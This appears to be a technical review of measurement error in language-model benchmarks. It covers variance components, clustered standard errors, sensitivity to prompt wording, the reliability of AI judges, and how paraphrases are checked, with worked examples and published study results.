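A developer who tests a model on only one task can't estimate the task component. Suppose that task is word problems, and the model is 14 points better at them than at mathematics tasks in general. All 1,000 results include that advantage, and no calculation on them can separate it from the model's overall ability. The 15.9-point figure could be calculated only because the example gave a task component of 0.02.

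A study with a single essay topic combines the variance between people with the person-by-topic variance. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". With Smith's variance components, one topic and two raters, an analyst would compute a coefficient of 0.40 / 0.48, or 0.83, where the 0.40 includes a person-by-topic variance of 0.15. For a claim about writing in general, that 0.15 belongs with the error, and the coefficient is 0.25 / 0.48, or 0.52.

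More essays on the same topic would not correct this inflation. Repeating the study with another topic would not help either, as long as each analysis still covers only one. Brennan describes organizations that declare their essay scoring reliable after many such studies, each with a different topic and all with high agreement between raters. Each result is inflated for the same reason, so their average is inflated too. Brennan recommends an additional study, which can be smaller, in which the same people write on at least two topics.

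Estimating a variance component takes at least two conditions, and even four give a poor estimate. In the simulated ratings of language learners' requests discussed earlier, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* estimates the component for instruction wording at 0.053 from four wordings, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. In the same data, agreement between repeated runs can overstate how reliable a rating is. Runs with one wording and one AI rater agree closely, at about 0.93 on a standard measure of agreement, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating is only 0.74 once it accounts for variation across wordings and raters. Five runs raise the coefficient to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two wordings and two AI raters raise it to 0.88.

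### Questions that belong together

The usual standard error also assumes that instances are independent, but in many benchmarks they come in groups. A reading test may ask twelve questions about one passage. If the model misunderstands the passage, it may get most of them wrong, so its twelve answers contain less information than twelve answers about separate passages.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, borrowed clustered standard errors from the social sciences when most question-and-answer benchmarks came without error bars. The method adds a term to the ordinary variance of the average score to account for related questions. To calculate this term, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average for each pair of questions in the same group, sums the products, and divides by the square of the number of questions. The products tend to be positive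 if the model usually gets related questions right or wrong together, and to cancel out if the answers are unrelated.

Miller computed clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

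An evaluator can also treat each task as a cluster when computing the standard error. With twenty tasks in one format and the invented components above, this would give about 3.7 points, but the correct figure is 4.9. Clustering captures the differences between tasks but misses the format component, because the shared format shifts all the scores together. With only one task there is only one cluster, so the deviations from the average cancel out and the formula gives a standard error of practically zero.

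Miller also recommends that evaluators comparing two models on the same questions analyze the difference in scores on each question, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. This halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. If the scores on individual questions are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, then by Miller's formula an evaluator needs about 730 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The article gives 969 because it puts the reduction in variance at a third instead of a half. Software libraries such as *evalci* (2026) include such calculations.

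### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population. That makes sense for a claim about how a model does on similar questions, but sometimes an evaluator only wants to know how it does on the benchmark itself.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The best estimate of each may be the same number, but the uncertainty differs. If the developer only cares about the original 1,000 word problems, the choice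 of instances is no longer a source of error. With the invented components, the standard error would then be at most 0.7 points, about half the usual figure.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can lead to different conclusions about which model is better. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes pairs of models that may differ significantly in accuracy on a benchmark but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer choosing between such models would have good evidence that one did better on the published questions, but much weaker evidence that it would do better on new ones.

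Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. Such a model usually estimates the odds that a given AI system answers a given question correctly, rather than averaging right and wrong answers directly. Predicted accuracies therefore stay between 0% and 100%, unlike the interval in the one-task example. The odds depend on the system's ability and the question's difficulty, and the model treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. It can also use results from many AI systems to estimate how hard each question is.

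They tested it on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, typically that question difficulties follow a bell curve. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and doing so may reveal faults in the benchmark.

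The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies" has models judge whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each fallacies problem, but their performance varied more across table problems. Repeating the same questions would therefore improve precision more for the fallacies score than for the tables score, which mainly needs new questions.

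A claim about generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those tested, so the standard error of about 1.4 points for the developer's word problems applies to this claim.

### Estimates from real benchmarks

The size of each component depends on the benchmark. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the components for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The study used 200 questions, four wordings of the instructions, three language models, three settings for output randomness, and eight repetitions. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance of the average score. The terms involving the wording accounted for 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

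Those shares apply to a score averaged over 200 questions and four wordings. With a single wording, the wording terms would have been four times as large, or about a tenth of the total. The 2.7% also excludes larger format changes, such as a switch from multiple choice to free response, because Messing requires all wordings to keep the same answer format and the same amount of reasoning. Experiments that allow more variation in the prompt have found much larger effects.

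The result also depends on Messing's decision to exclude a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the models' responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer, and Messing excluded it because it didn't meet the requirement of a common answer format. If Messing had kept it and counted the unfinished responses as wrong, the share of variance related to wording would have been 70%. The exclusion is reasonable if evaluators always ask for a letter. But users often write unclear instructions, so the excluded prompt may be more informative for a claim about what they will experience.

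For MMLU, it is better to use as many different questions as possible before repeating any. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan guided by the variance components. Once the available questions ran out, that plan allocated the remaining budget to other wordings.

Messing found a very different pattern on AILuminate, a benchmark in which language models judge whether other models' responses are safe. Three judges rated responses from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement among judges about particular responses added 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions had almost no effect on its own, though some judges reacted to it more than others. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.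 A full design at 120 times the cost would improve on that by only another 5%.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates the uncertainty from tasks in the wider sense, using scores for more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. Differences in average difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. All of that variance adds uncertainty when a percentage from one benchmark is used as a measure of general ability. It affects rankings less, because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score. Rankings become less reliable when a benchmark suits some kinds of model better than others, and the interactions of benchmark with architecture, contributor and type of training accounted for a further 11.5% of the variance. These estimates are rough because they are based on only six benchmarks.

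Hardy and colleagues also found pairs of questions that were still related after controlling for general ability and each question's source benchmark. Clustered standard errors would not account for these links, because an evaluator can only group questions that visibly belong together.

### Disagreement that more instances cannot remove

A confidence interval based on one judge and one prompt wording can become less reliable as the sample grows. Messing showed this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. Three AI judges scored the same pairs, each with five wordings of the instructions. Messing then calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording, and checked how often they contained the average over all the judges and wordings. The intervals performed reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but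 with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around one judge's scores.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this means for rankings. If a judge is strict with everyone, the order of the models stays the same. The trouble comes from a judge that favours particular models, for instance because it likes their style. Anand's formula divides this model-by-judge component by the number of judges, and the number of instances does not appear in it. With a single judge and unlimited instances, the generalizability coefficient can therefore rise no higher than

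model / (model + model-by-judge)

where the two words again stand for variance components. The format component in the developer's formula behaves in the same way, since it is divided only by the number of formats.

Anand measured this ceiling with about 350,000 judgments. In the main study, nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) from 0 to 5. The ceiling was 0.600 for prompts from MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, below the 0.8 that testers often require. Three of the judges were included for experimental purposes, one of them deliberately weak. When only the six current models served as judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798 on MT-Bench and was above 0.8 on the other three sets of prompts. The algebra guarantees that there is a ceiling, but its height depends on which judges an evaluator accepts.

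The scoring method matters at least as much. When Anand replaced the general marking scheme with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data. When judges only had to choose the better of two responses, the ceiling was 0.986, which is almost no limit. That figure comes from just 11 systems, and the order of the responses affects comparisons. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Showing each pair in both orders removes most of this bias, but adding prompts in the same order would not reduce it.

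The same reasoning applies to software agents, which need a harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 computer tasks with results for 17 models. The published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the sixteen pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all sixteen pairs.

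### Tasks and prompts that nobody sampled

The formulas assume that the tasks, formats and instances in a test are random draws from a defined population. Evaluators rarely have such a population. They use existing benchmarks and prompts that they think of or that others have used. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, compares a basic prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt with added reference material, and treats them as a sample from a larger population of common strategies. This assumption is convenient, but somebody selected these three distinct techniques, and it is hard to say what a fourth random draw would be.

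A poor selection can bias the estimated components in either direction. If the developer takes all twenty tasks from school textbooks, the model's accuracy may hardly vary between them. The estimated task component and the standard error will then be misleadingly small, although the model may be unable to write a proof. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* describes the same problem with wordings. Near-identical paraphrases hide the effect of wording, while paraphrases that change the marking criteria exaggerate it. The tutorial recommends fixing the criteria first and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent.

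Messing accepts that the method cannot show whether the questions cover the construct. A test of toxic language that contains no coded hate speech will produce a precise estimate of something narrower than toxic language. Generalizability theory can measure the uncertainty from sampling within a population, but not construct underrepresentation, which occurs when the population itself leaves out part of the construct.

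The developer can make the assumption more realistic by defining what counts as a mathematics task, listing as many as possible, and drawing twenty at random. The standard error of 3.8 points would then apply to the average over that list, and critics could check the list for omissions. Alternatively, the developer can treat the twenty tasks as fixed, as Jones did with his essay topics. Removing the task component lowers the standard error in the last design to about 2.0 points, but the claim then covers only the model's average accuracy on those twenty tasks.

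## How far scores move when prompts are reworded or reformatted

In the invented example above, a model's accuracy varied across prompt formats with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. In real experiments, accuracy has moved by as little as a fraction of a point and as much as 76 points. Those experiments do not all measure the same effect, because they changed different things, tested models of very different strengths and scored the answers in different ways.

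### Which changes keep the problem the same

The mildest changes are to layout. In a multiple-choice arithmetic question, an evaluator might label the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D, or separate them with commas instead of line breaks. No human reader would think the question had changed. Reordering the options doesn't affect the arithmetic either, unless one option refers to others, as in "both A and B".

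Rewording the instruction also preserves the problem if the task stays the same, as when "choose the best answer" becomes "select the correct option". If the new instruction no longer specifies that the reply should be a letter, the arithmetic is the same but the model has to infer the answer format.

Adding solved examples to a prompt changes more than its wording or format. Evaluators call such a prompt "few-shot", and a prompt without examples "zero-shot". The examples show the model how to set out its answer, but they may also show it how to solve the problem. A few-shot score therefore supports a claim about a model given worked solutions, which most users never supply.

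Switching from multiple choice to free response changes what the test measures. The model described earlier, which solves 647 of the 1,000 word problems and guesses at the rest, would drop from about 735 correct answers to 647. The drop would come only from losing the benefit of guessing, so it would not mean that the model is unstable.

Experimenters also reword the question itself, which can easily change more than they intend. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had an AI model replace words in benchmark questions with synonyms. In an MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", although the experimenters had told it to keep specialist terms. The change makes the question harder for a student who knows Maslow's theory by its usual name.

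Across 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging the sentences lowered it by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure. But the synonyms could have lowered accuracy more partly because they replaced technical terms. On SQuAD, where models have to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage, the researchers left the answer's wording intact, and the two kinds of change had similar effects, 3.4 and 2.7 points.

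### The first large effects

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that samples plausible prompt formats for a task and estimates the range of accuracy across them. The formats differ in features such as capitalization, spacing and separators. The widest range was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. This was the most extreme case in a large experiment, so it is not a good estimate of the typical effect. But the sensitivity remained in larger models, with more examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions.

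Sclar and colleagues also found that a format's scores on one model correlated only weakly with its scores on another. Comparing two models in a single, arbitrarily chosen format may therefore favour one of them by chance.

Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that small changes to multiple-choice tests such as MMLU moved models by up to eight places on leaderboards. The evaluators reordered the answer options or changed how they determined which option a model had selected. The second change affects scoring, and later work suggests that scoring explains much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

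### Results on newer models

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) combined six ways of labelling the options, seven separators, six option orders, 13 instruction wordings, and either no examples or five, which gives 6,552 versions of each question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) kept the instruction and options fixed and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write five paraphrases of each question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made 15 kinds of change, including typos, stray quotation marks and full paraphrases.

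| Study | Models | Versions of each question | Effect on scores | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habba and colleagues | 5 small open models | 6,552 | Differences of more than 10 points | Order varies with the prompt |
| Lunardi and colleagues | 34 | 6 | On MMLU, 28 models do worse on paraphrases | Kendall correlation above 0.9 on all six benchmarks |
| Kostić and colleagues | 23 | 3 | Average MMLU drop of 7.7 points (synonyms) or 1.6 (syntax) | Kendall correlation 0.98 to 0.99 on MMLU, 0.87 to 0.93 on two other benchmarks |
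| Romanou and colleagues | 8, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 16 | Average drop of 2.6 to 11.5 points, counting the worst change of each type | Order of six open models changes in 63% of cases |

(A Kendall correlation compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if they agree on which model is better in every pair, and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs.)

In the most dramatic result from Habba and colleagues, the accuracy of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag depending on the prompt. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and one of the option orders puts the correct answer first. A model that nearly always picked the first option would score close to 100% in that order and close to zero when the correct answer came last, so this bias alone could produce almost the whole range.

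Other effects in the same data are smaller but harder to dismiss. Mistral 7B's accuracy varied by 8 points with the wording of the instructions, after averaging over all other features. OLMo scored highest with Greek letters as option labels, which ranked third for Mistral. Adding examples to the prompt generally narrowed the range of scores, but it still exceeded 20 points in the results Habba and colleagues plot.

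Romanou and colleagues tested two stronger models and found that the drop in score depended heavily on the type of change. Three kinds of paraphrase each lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points, but typos lowered it by 4.3 and runs of extra spaces by 6.5. Each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo. GPT-5's score fell by up to 5.7 points with paraphrases and 9.3 with typos. However, they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it scored 74% on the clean questions, below the 82% of the much smaller Qwen3 32B, so these drops may not apply when GPT-5 has more time to reason. For Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss from three such changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

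An AI judge examined 2,400 questions altered with typos and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. Human experts largely agreed with it on a smaller sample. It is less clear whether altered prompts in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, still pose the same question. When the experimenters split words in the prompt, models copied the splits into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so programs with sound logic failed to run. This is a fault, because a user who pasted in damaged text would want the model to repair it, but it is weak evidence that the model cannot program.

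Some of the largest drops seem to have occurred because the model didn't answer in the required format. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 43% to 22% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. When the prompt also included examples, adding quotation marks lowered the score from 33% to 11%. Random guessing would earn roughly 20% to 25% on these benchmarks, so a score of 11% suggests that the scoring program often found no answer. The program accepted only a letter inside a special tag, and the quotation marks may have led the model to omit the tag.

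### The case that rigid scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity arises because scoring methods miss correct answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the templates differed in the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of reply. They scored the answers on five of the benchmarks in two ways.

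The first was the rigid scoring common in earlier work. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the most likely one as the answer, rather than checking a written reply. This can go wrong if, for example, the template asks for a sentence beginning "I have chosen option", because the model may put little probability on a bare option at the start of its reply. On NarrativeQA, which has questions about novels and film scripts, the program counts the words that the reply shares with a reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference is "50 years". By contrast, the program for MATH, a set of competition problems, extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to check whether it is equivalent to the correct one.

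For the second method, Hua and colleagues gave another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the AI judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

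They also ranked the models under each template and calculated the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings. Like Kendall's measure, Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | AI judge, same models | AI judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
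| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH row supports the argument particularly well because a program that recognizes every correct form of an answer gives rankings as stable as the AI judge's, so the remedy need not be an AI judge. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, a smaller relative of the model with the 76-point range. Its standard deviation across prompts fell from 14 points to 2 under the AI judge, so they reject the explanation that newer models have fixed the problem.

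The last column of the table makes rankings look more stable than they are among similar models. It includes three commercial models that, on ARC-Challenge at least, all score well above the four open ones, so many of the pairs are easy to order. It is fairer to compare the two methods on the four open models alone. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for these models rises from 0.15 to 0.50, but their order still depends a good deal on the template.

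To check the AI judge, three students marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's overall, but less so on NarrativeQA. In the students' marking, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 88% of the questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but on only 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of the GPQA questions. On the other 48% of GPQA questions, Gemma 2 was right with some templates and wrong with others, even though its average accuracy barely changed.

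Rigid scoring cannot explain all the other findings either. Hua and colleagues did not reword the benchmark questions, reorder the options or add typos. Lunardi and colleagues did score rigidly, taking the model's most probable answer token, but they kept the instruction and answer format the same for every paraphrase. A mismatch between format and scoring should therefore affect all six versions of a question in much the same way, yet models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions. Some of that variation may come from imperfect paraphrases, which Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge need further manual checking.

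### Rewording the judge's instructions

An AI judge also works from a prompt, and Hua and colleagues did not vary its wording, though they tried a second judge model on ARC-Challenge and got almost the same results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of changing the judge's instructions while keeping the responses the same.

In one study, researchers wrote four paraphrases of each of a set of existing judge prompts, which ask a model to rate answers. Human annotators rated the extent to which the wordings asked for the same evaluation, and the average was 76 out of 100. When five judge models repeated their ratings with the same wording, agreement was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Across the five wordings, agreement averaged 0.47 for ratings of whether answers were correct and 0.28 for the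 prompts based on MT-Bench, which ask for a rating of a chat response from 1 to 10.

Subasic and colleagues then had a judge rank four models using 100 samples per task. For the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the average Kendall correlation between rankings from different prompt wordings was 0.18. This means two wordings put a given pair of models in the same order only about 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last. But on a set of everyday dialogues, all five wordings of the MT-Bench prompt produced the same ranking. On dialogues in which the speakers have assigned personalities, the correlation was 0.80.

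These results weaken Hua and colleagues' reply but don't overturn it. Replacing a rigid program with an AI judge may only move the sensitivity from the tested model's prompt to the judge's. How serious this is depends on the judge's task. In the multiple-choice experiments, the judge only had to recognize whether a reply meant option B, and people almost always agreed with it. The SQuAD v2 judge had to rate completeness and accuracy from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for interpretation. The four models may also have been nearly tied on SQuAD v2, in which case very small changes in the ratings could reorder them.

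The MT-Bench prompts had the lower agreement on individual ratings but the more stable rankings. This can happen when a wording makes the judge harsher with every model, which changes the ratings but not the order, as with the strict judges discussed earlier.

### What reconciles the results

The scoring method probably explains many of the most extreme figures, such as Gemma's range from 25% to 90%. When scoring accepted any correct form of an answer, the standard deviation across templates on ARC-Challenge was about 0.4 to 2 points for all seven models. This result covers only changes in layout and instructions, so it may not hold for typos or reworded questions.

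A model's strength also affects how far its score falls, but stronger models do not always lose less. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the more accurate ones also gave more consistent answers, with a correlation of 0.79. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost less on SQuAD and on a test of clinical advice, but more on MMLU. Part of the reason for the MMLU result is that when a model is already guessing, its score has little room to fall. Llama 3.2 1B scored 26% on the original questions and fell by less than one point when words were replaced with synonyms, while the best models fell by 8 to 10 points.

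Sensitivity to wording may depend on how hard the task is for the particular model. Under any wording, a model will usually get questions that are easy for it right and those far beyond its ability wrong, so the answers that flip are to questions in between. Habba and colleagues found some questions that a model got right in every version and others that it got wrong in every version. The effect of difficulty would explain why Gemma 2's results were consistent on 86% of ARC-Challenge questions but on only 52% of the much harder GPQA questions. A strong model's answers may be stable on an old benchmark but vary as much as a weak model's on problems at the limit of its ability.

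Average scores hide many of these flips. Suppose the developer rewords the instruction for the 1,000 word problems, and 90 correct answers become wrong while 80 wrong answers become correct. The score drops from 735 to 725, or one percentage point, even though 170 problems switched between correct and wrong.

Romanou and colleagues measured this variation in individual answers. For each model, they separated the variance between questions, which is high if the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong, from the variance within questions, which is high if the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. Variance within questions made up roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each version was run only once and random variation between runs is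 counted as an effect of the prompt. They are compatible with Messing's much smaller share for MMLU, which describes an average score, where most changes between right and wrong cancel out.

Findings about rankings differ partly because some groups of models are easier to rank than others. The 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested had average accuracies from 24% to 87%, so losing a few points seldom dropped one model below another. Romanou and colleagues ranked six models, two of which were less than two points apart on the original questions, and counted any change of order. They found a change in 63% of cases, partly because this criterion is strict. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six counts as a change, even though the Spearman correlation is still 0.94. Some changes were larger, and the average correlation fell to between 0.63 and 0.67 with quotation marks or line breaks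 around the prompt.

A buyer choosing between a model that scores 87% and one that scores 60% can thus mostly ignore the prompt's wording, if the scoring recognizes correct answers in any form, but should not rely on a two-point lead measured with one prompt. The school with the tutoring application needs to know how many problems the model solves under every reasonable wording, because its pupils will phrase the same question in different ways and each will see only one answer. An average score does not show that number.

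## Methods for testing a model on many paraphrased prompts

To find out how many problems a model solves under every reasonable wording, an evaluator has to write paraphrases, check that they keep the original meaning, run the model on them and combine the results. Some evaluators reword only the instruction template, the text that accompanies every question in a benchmark, such as "Solve the problem and reply with one letter". Each new template gives a new score for the whole benchmark. Others reword the questions themselves, which takes far more paraphrases but shows which questions the model answers reliably.

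### Writing and checking the paraphrases

Evaluators usually have a language model write the paraphrases. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reword questions from six benchmarks. Each request included a cue for how to reword the question, such as by reordering the clauses, compressing the text or adopting a polite or casual tone, so that the paraphrases would differ from one another.

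They then removed near-copies, because keeping them would make a model look more consistent across paraphrases than it is. They counted the words that a paraphrase shared with the original, divided that count by the length of the shorter text, and discarded the paraphrase if the result was above 0.8. For example, this filter would remove "How many loaves did she sell that day?" as a paraphrase of "How many loaves does she sell that day?" because the two questions share seven of their eight words.

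The remaining paraphrases had to pass two automatic checks. First, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each one had the same meaning and the same answer as the original. Then an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, scored each pair in both directions, and both scores had to exceed 0.75. Scoring both directions catches paraphrases that lose information, such as "The baker sold bread", which follows from "The baker sold 14 loaves of bread" but does not imply it. Finally, five people judged 1,072 pairs, one person to a pair, and agreed with the automatic verdict on 97% to 98% of them.

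For mathematics problems, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also requires every rewording to keep the original numbers and correct answer.

A high pass rate means little if the changes being judged are trivial. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering prompts automatically, therefore combines the judge's verdict with edit distance, which measures how much of the text has changed. It also includes a control with alterations that deliberately change the content. The judge accepted 15% of these as having the same meaning, compared with 67% of the alterations that the service offers for robustness tests. Formatting changes always passed, but word-level changes passed only 74% of the time, so an evaluator would need to filter the word-level changes before using them.

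### How a bad paraphrase creates false sensitivity

A paraphrase can accidentally change a problem's correct answer. Suppose a word problem says that a baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many after lunch, for a total of 42. If a paraphrase says that she sells 14 loaves in the morning and has sold twice as many by closing time, the total is 28. A model that answers 28 is marked wrong because the answer key still lists 42, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the rewording confused the model.

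Errors in paraphrases are often subtle. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), one question was which two terms describe weather, and one option was "wind direction and amount of erosion". The paraphrase, "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows", describes the same things, but two annotators objected that it no longer consists of two terms. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) excluded paraphrases of survey questions that changed their scope or strength, for example by replacing "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary", which left 89 of 108 pairs. The researchers fixed the list of exclusions before they had any model results, so they could not choose exclusions to suit the findings.

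Typos can also remove information from a prompt. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), human checkers found that 88% of prompts kept their content at the lowest typo rate and 63% at the highest. Kostić and colleagues had their paraphrasing model list every word it replaced. This makes errors easier to find, but the model still renamed Maslow's hierarchy.

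Such errors lower a score more when the evaluator uses a stricter measure, so stricter measures need more accurate paraphrases. Suppose a model solves 735 of 1,000 problems regardless of wording, but 5% of the paraphrases change the correct answer. With one paraphrase per problem, its score drops to about 698, a loss of nearly four percentage points. If the evaluator instead writes ten paraphrases per problem and counts only the problems that the model solves under all ten, the score drops to about 440, because the chance that all ten paraphrases are sound is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

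### Average, maximum and combined scores

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued early on for testing models on many prompts in *State of What Art?*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 5,000 instruction templates for 25 tasks. Ten tasks came from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and fifteen came from BIG-Bench Hard. Some templates were direct rewordings. For others, the model first described the task and then wrote instructions from that description. A human checker accepted 90% of the LMENTRY templates and 84% of the BIG-Bench Hard templates. For 14 further tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues used templates that other researchers had written by hand.

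The study tested 16 open models with between 80 million and 15 billion parameters, all small by current standards. On the vast majority of tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instructions differed from the top three by average or maximum score across paraphrased templates. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the score of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by an average of 28 points and raised that of a larger version by 46.

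Some of this movement is due to chance. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, reports that a few LMENTRY tasks have only 26 instances, so a single answer can change a score by almost four percentage points. The scoring was also rigid, and the dispute described earlier suggests that rigid scoring can exaggerate sensitivity. On BIG-Bench Hard, where every prompt showed an example of the expected answer format, the model rankings were much more consistent across templates.

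Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to combine the results depends on who will use them, and propose three scores.

| Score | Calculation | Intended user |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean accuracy over all templates | A model developer reporting how a new model performs |
| Maximum | Accuracy with the best template | A company building one application with a fixed template |
| Combined | Maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)) | Someone choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a chatbot |

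On an LMENTRY task about rhyming words, for example, the model Falcon-Instruct 7B had a maximum of 0.74 but an average of 0.17. Its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32. A model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.50 would get 0.54. Falcon would be the better choice for a company that can find the best template for it and keep using that template, but the other model would suit a chatbot whose users write their own prompts.

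When scores are noisy, the highest score among many templates is partly due to luck. If 100 templates all had a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator scored each on a separate set of 100 questions, the best would score about 62% by chance. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise testing the winning template on new questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that even with 200 examples, the template that won most often typically came first in no more than 60% of repeated evaluations.

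Bad paraphrases hardly changed the model rankings on any of the three scores. Kendall correlations between rankings before and after the human check ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, excluding one task whose scoring program appeared faulty. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that evaluators may not need to check paraphrases by hand. That is reasonable for rankings based on an average over a hundred or more templates, but it does not apply to measures that require success under every wording.

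### Estimating the spread from a small share of the calls

Evaluators can estimate a model's average performance across paraphrases without testing every paraphrase on every question. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on a small budget, they gave each question one randomly chosen template, so a single pass used no more prompts than an ordinary evaluation. They repeated this 20 times.

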